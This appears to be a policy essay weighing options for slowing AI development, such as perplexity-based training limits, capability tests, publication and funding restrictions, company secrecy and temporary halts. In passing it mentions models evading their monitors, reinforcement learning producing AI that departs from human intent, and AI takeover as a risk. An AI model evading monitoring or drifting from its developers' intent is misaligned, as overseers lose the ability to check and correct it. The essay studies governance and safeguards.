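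### Pachocki's limit on results

Inspectors could avoid this problem by measuring finished models, since a better method should produce a better model even if it uses little compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers pretraining loss a better basis for slowing AI than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits of this kind in November 2026. He uses perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, or a typical probability of 37%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, a typical probability of about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

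*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Later limits would follow the same pattern.

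Pachocki intended this for voluntary pacing, in which companies deliberately slow development. Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic in December, describes the limits as self-imposed by each company. Neither was designing a ban or a way to catch someone hiding a model.

Comparing companies would take some care even if all of them cooperated, because their software splits words into different numbers of pieces. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.2, the loss per piece is 0.6 when the word is split into two pieces and 0.4 when it is split into three. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per piece would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees answered that this is easy to correct, which seems right, since one can calculate loss per word or per character instead.

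### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan accepts that loss is a useful measurement but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could stop the wrong model. Faisal explains that such a limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.88 against 0.90, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, against 149 for o3.

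A company could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on Kaplan's post, describes this as a way around the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. (All three work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and favors slowing it.) Auditors would notice a missing letter, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed what it trained its models to predict, perhaps for good reasons.

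Limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would add three other measurements to loss:

- how capable a model is after all its training, using something like Epoch's index
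- whether it can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan would combine these measurements with Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had suggested a longer wait, perhaps nine months, in *How to pace the US frontier*.

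Kaplan's additions would catch o3, but inspectors would again have to monitor research, because they would need to check which models are doing AI research and how much they contribute. Loss limits have the same problem. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that auditors looking for manipulation would have to read the pretraining code and data. Without that access, a loss limit depends on the company's good faith, which a rival government would not accept.

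Neither version would stop the search for better methods. Lorica notes that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that people have made but not yet used. If methods improved threefold a year for three years under a fixed limit, anyone who then broke the limit would have methods 27 times as efficient. Someone who stole the methods could get the same advantage without doing the research. Models at the limit would also become 27 times cheaper to train, so many more people could reach it, and the coalition would have to watch them too.

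The limit might not work for long even if everybody obeyed it. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and companies could improve the rule later. But they would support it much more strongly if it also limited research into better pretraining methods, and they have published a proposal for doing so.

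### Testing for gains that compute cannot explain

Inspectors could also use Kaplan's capability score to test finished models for unexplained improvements. They could compare each model's score with the score expected from its declared compute, and ask the developer to explain any excess. Scher thinks such tests would be most useful where governments will not accept closer inspection.

A sudden jump in scores would be easy to notice. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. But inspectors could not have determined from the score alone whether OpenAI had found a new method or used more compute for reinforcement learning, so the declaration would have to cover every stage of training.

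Gradual progress would be harder to detect. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of almost seven points. Among the downloadable models that Ivanov studied, scores at the same pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year. About a year of such progress could therefore fit within the uncertainty of a single score. Inspectors could narrow the range with more tests.

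The comparison also depends on accurate compute figures. According to Faisal, outsiders had long overestimated how much compute the largest models took to train. Anyone who had tested Claude models against those estimates would have attributed gains from better methods to compute, and found no unexplained gains.

To get better figures, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Lifland argues that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research needs this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Anthropic already publishes a snapshot of how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace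 of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Capability tests would come too late to prevent a discovery, because a model improves only after somebody has found the method and used it. They would also miss any model inspectors can't reach, including every model from a secret project.

### Restricting only publication and public money

Governments could instead let private research continue but ban the publication of new training methods and stop funding university research on them. Inspectors could find violations of the publication ban by reading what people post, without entering a laboratory. American courts might strike down that ban, however. Cutting public funding would be much easier, because a government can usually decide what research it pays for.

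The main weakness of funding limits is that other people can pay for the research. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Private laboratories could continue, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research.

A funding limit would probably affect AI less, because private companies already pay for most frontier research. Seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's table came from universities. If all university contributions stopped, each innovation mattered equally, and companies carried on as before, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to about 2.4-fold, and a hundredfold gain would take 5.2 years instead of 4.2. The delay could be shorter if companies hired the professors who lost their grants.

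Publication limits might achieve more, because they would keep hidden projects from using everyone else's discoveries and companies from building on one another's work. It is hard to say how much more, since the leading companies already withhold many of their best methods. A government could also run a secret project without publishing anything or applying for a grant.

### Relying on company secrecy

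Companies already have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret, so a government could encourage them to guard those methods better. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

If the leading companies stopped publishing and leaking, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which Scher puts at perhaps several months behind the frontier. This would delay outsiders once without permanently slowing their progress. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader whose methods become three times as efficient each year. The leader's methods are then about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If better secrecy extends the delay to a year, that advantage grows to threefold, but both can still improve threefold every year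 after that.

Even this delay depends on good security. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. The state most likely to run a hidden project would therefore be among those delayed least.

Slowing the leading companies would do more than secrecy to limit what rivals gain from copying or theft. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Secrecy doesn't slow the leaders, so anything eventually stolen is more valuable. It also makes their progress harder for outsiders to measure, which is why Mowshowitz wants every frontier laboratory to publish its loss figures.

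### A ban with an end date

A short ban might not need to control research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the American government could begin with a temporary pause, for example by requiring AI companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Inspectors would need to check only that the chips were running existing models for outside users. The pause would give governments time to set up rules under which training could resume.

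A less drastic option would limit the compute that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider an example company that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They don't expect a year's delay to be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use the time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

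The cap would need a fairly detailed check on research. Companies would log every computing job and classify it by whether it made AI more capable, and auditors would verify the logs and classifications. Larsen and Dean admit that the forbidden category is hard to define precisely, as MIRI's drafters also found when they wrote Article VIII, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the permitted compute for large gains in capability.

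Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed of development. A halt with an end date could easily lead to that blunder, because companies that knew when training would resume would have a strong incentive to spend the halt preparing better methods. After three years at the usual pace, their methods would be 27 times as efficient. To resume at the old level of capability, officials would have to set the new ceiling at one twenty-seventh of the largest earlier training run and raise it gradually from there. To choose that ceiling, they would need to know what the companies had discovered.

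Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. That depends on what people do with the time. A year could be enough to build secure data centers, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty, but it is probably too short to solve alignment.

Amodei disagrees about how much time is necessary. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A short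 slowdown without research inspectors could be enough if Amodei is right, but would mainly be useful for setting up a longer one if Lifland is.

### How much research checking remains

The ratings below assume that governments already monitor large chip clusters. They are the author's judgments, not figures from a study.

| Option | Intrusiveness | Coverage of secret projects | Readiness | Check on research still needed? |
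|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling compute limits | Low at first, very high once they reach home computers | Weak below the size that outsiders can find | Fairly ready for large clusters | Not to enforce the limits, but officials need to know how fast methods improve |
| Loss limits | Moderate | None | Companies can measure loss now, but have no common rule or judge | Yes, to detect manipulation and prevent an overhang |
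| Tests for unexplained gains | Low to moderate | None | Usable as a warning, not as proof | Only after an alarm |
| Publication and funding limits | High for authors, low for others | Indirect: fewer ideas to borrow | Funding limits are ready; publication limits face legal challenges | Review of papers and code before release |
| Company secrecy | Low | Indirect: a delay of months | In use, with weak security | No, but it leaves the companies' own research alone |
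| Temporary halt | Low if all chips serve customers | Weak | A short domestic halt is nearly ready | Not for a few months; yes for a long halt or a careful restart |

None of these options would reliably find a secret project, but neither would a ban on research. Inspectors would be more useful at known laboratories, where they could keep companies from accumulating better methods that somebody might later steal or use. The case for inspections is therefore weak for a six-month halt, which leaves little time to accumulate such methods, and gets stronger the longer a halt is meant to last.
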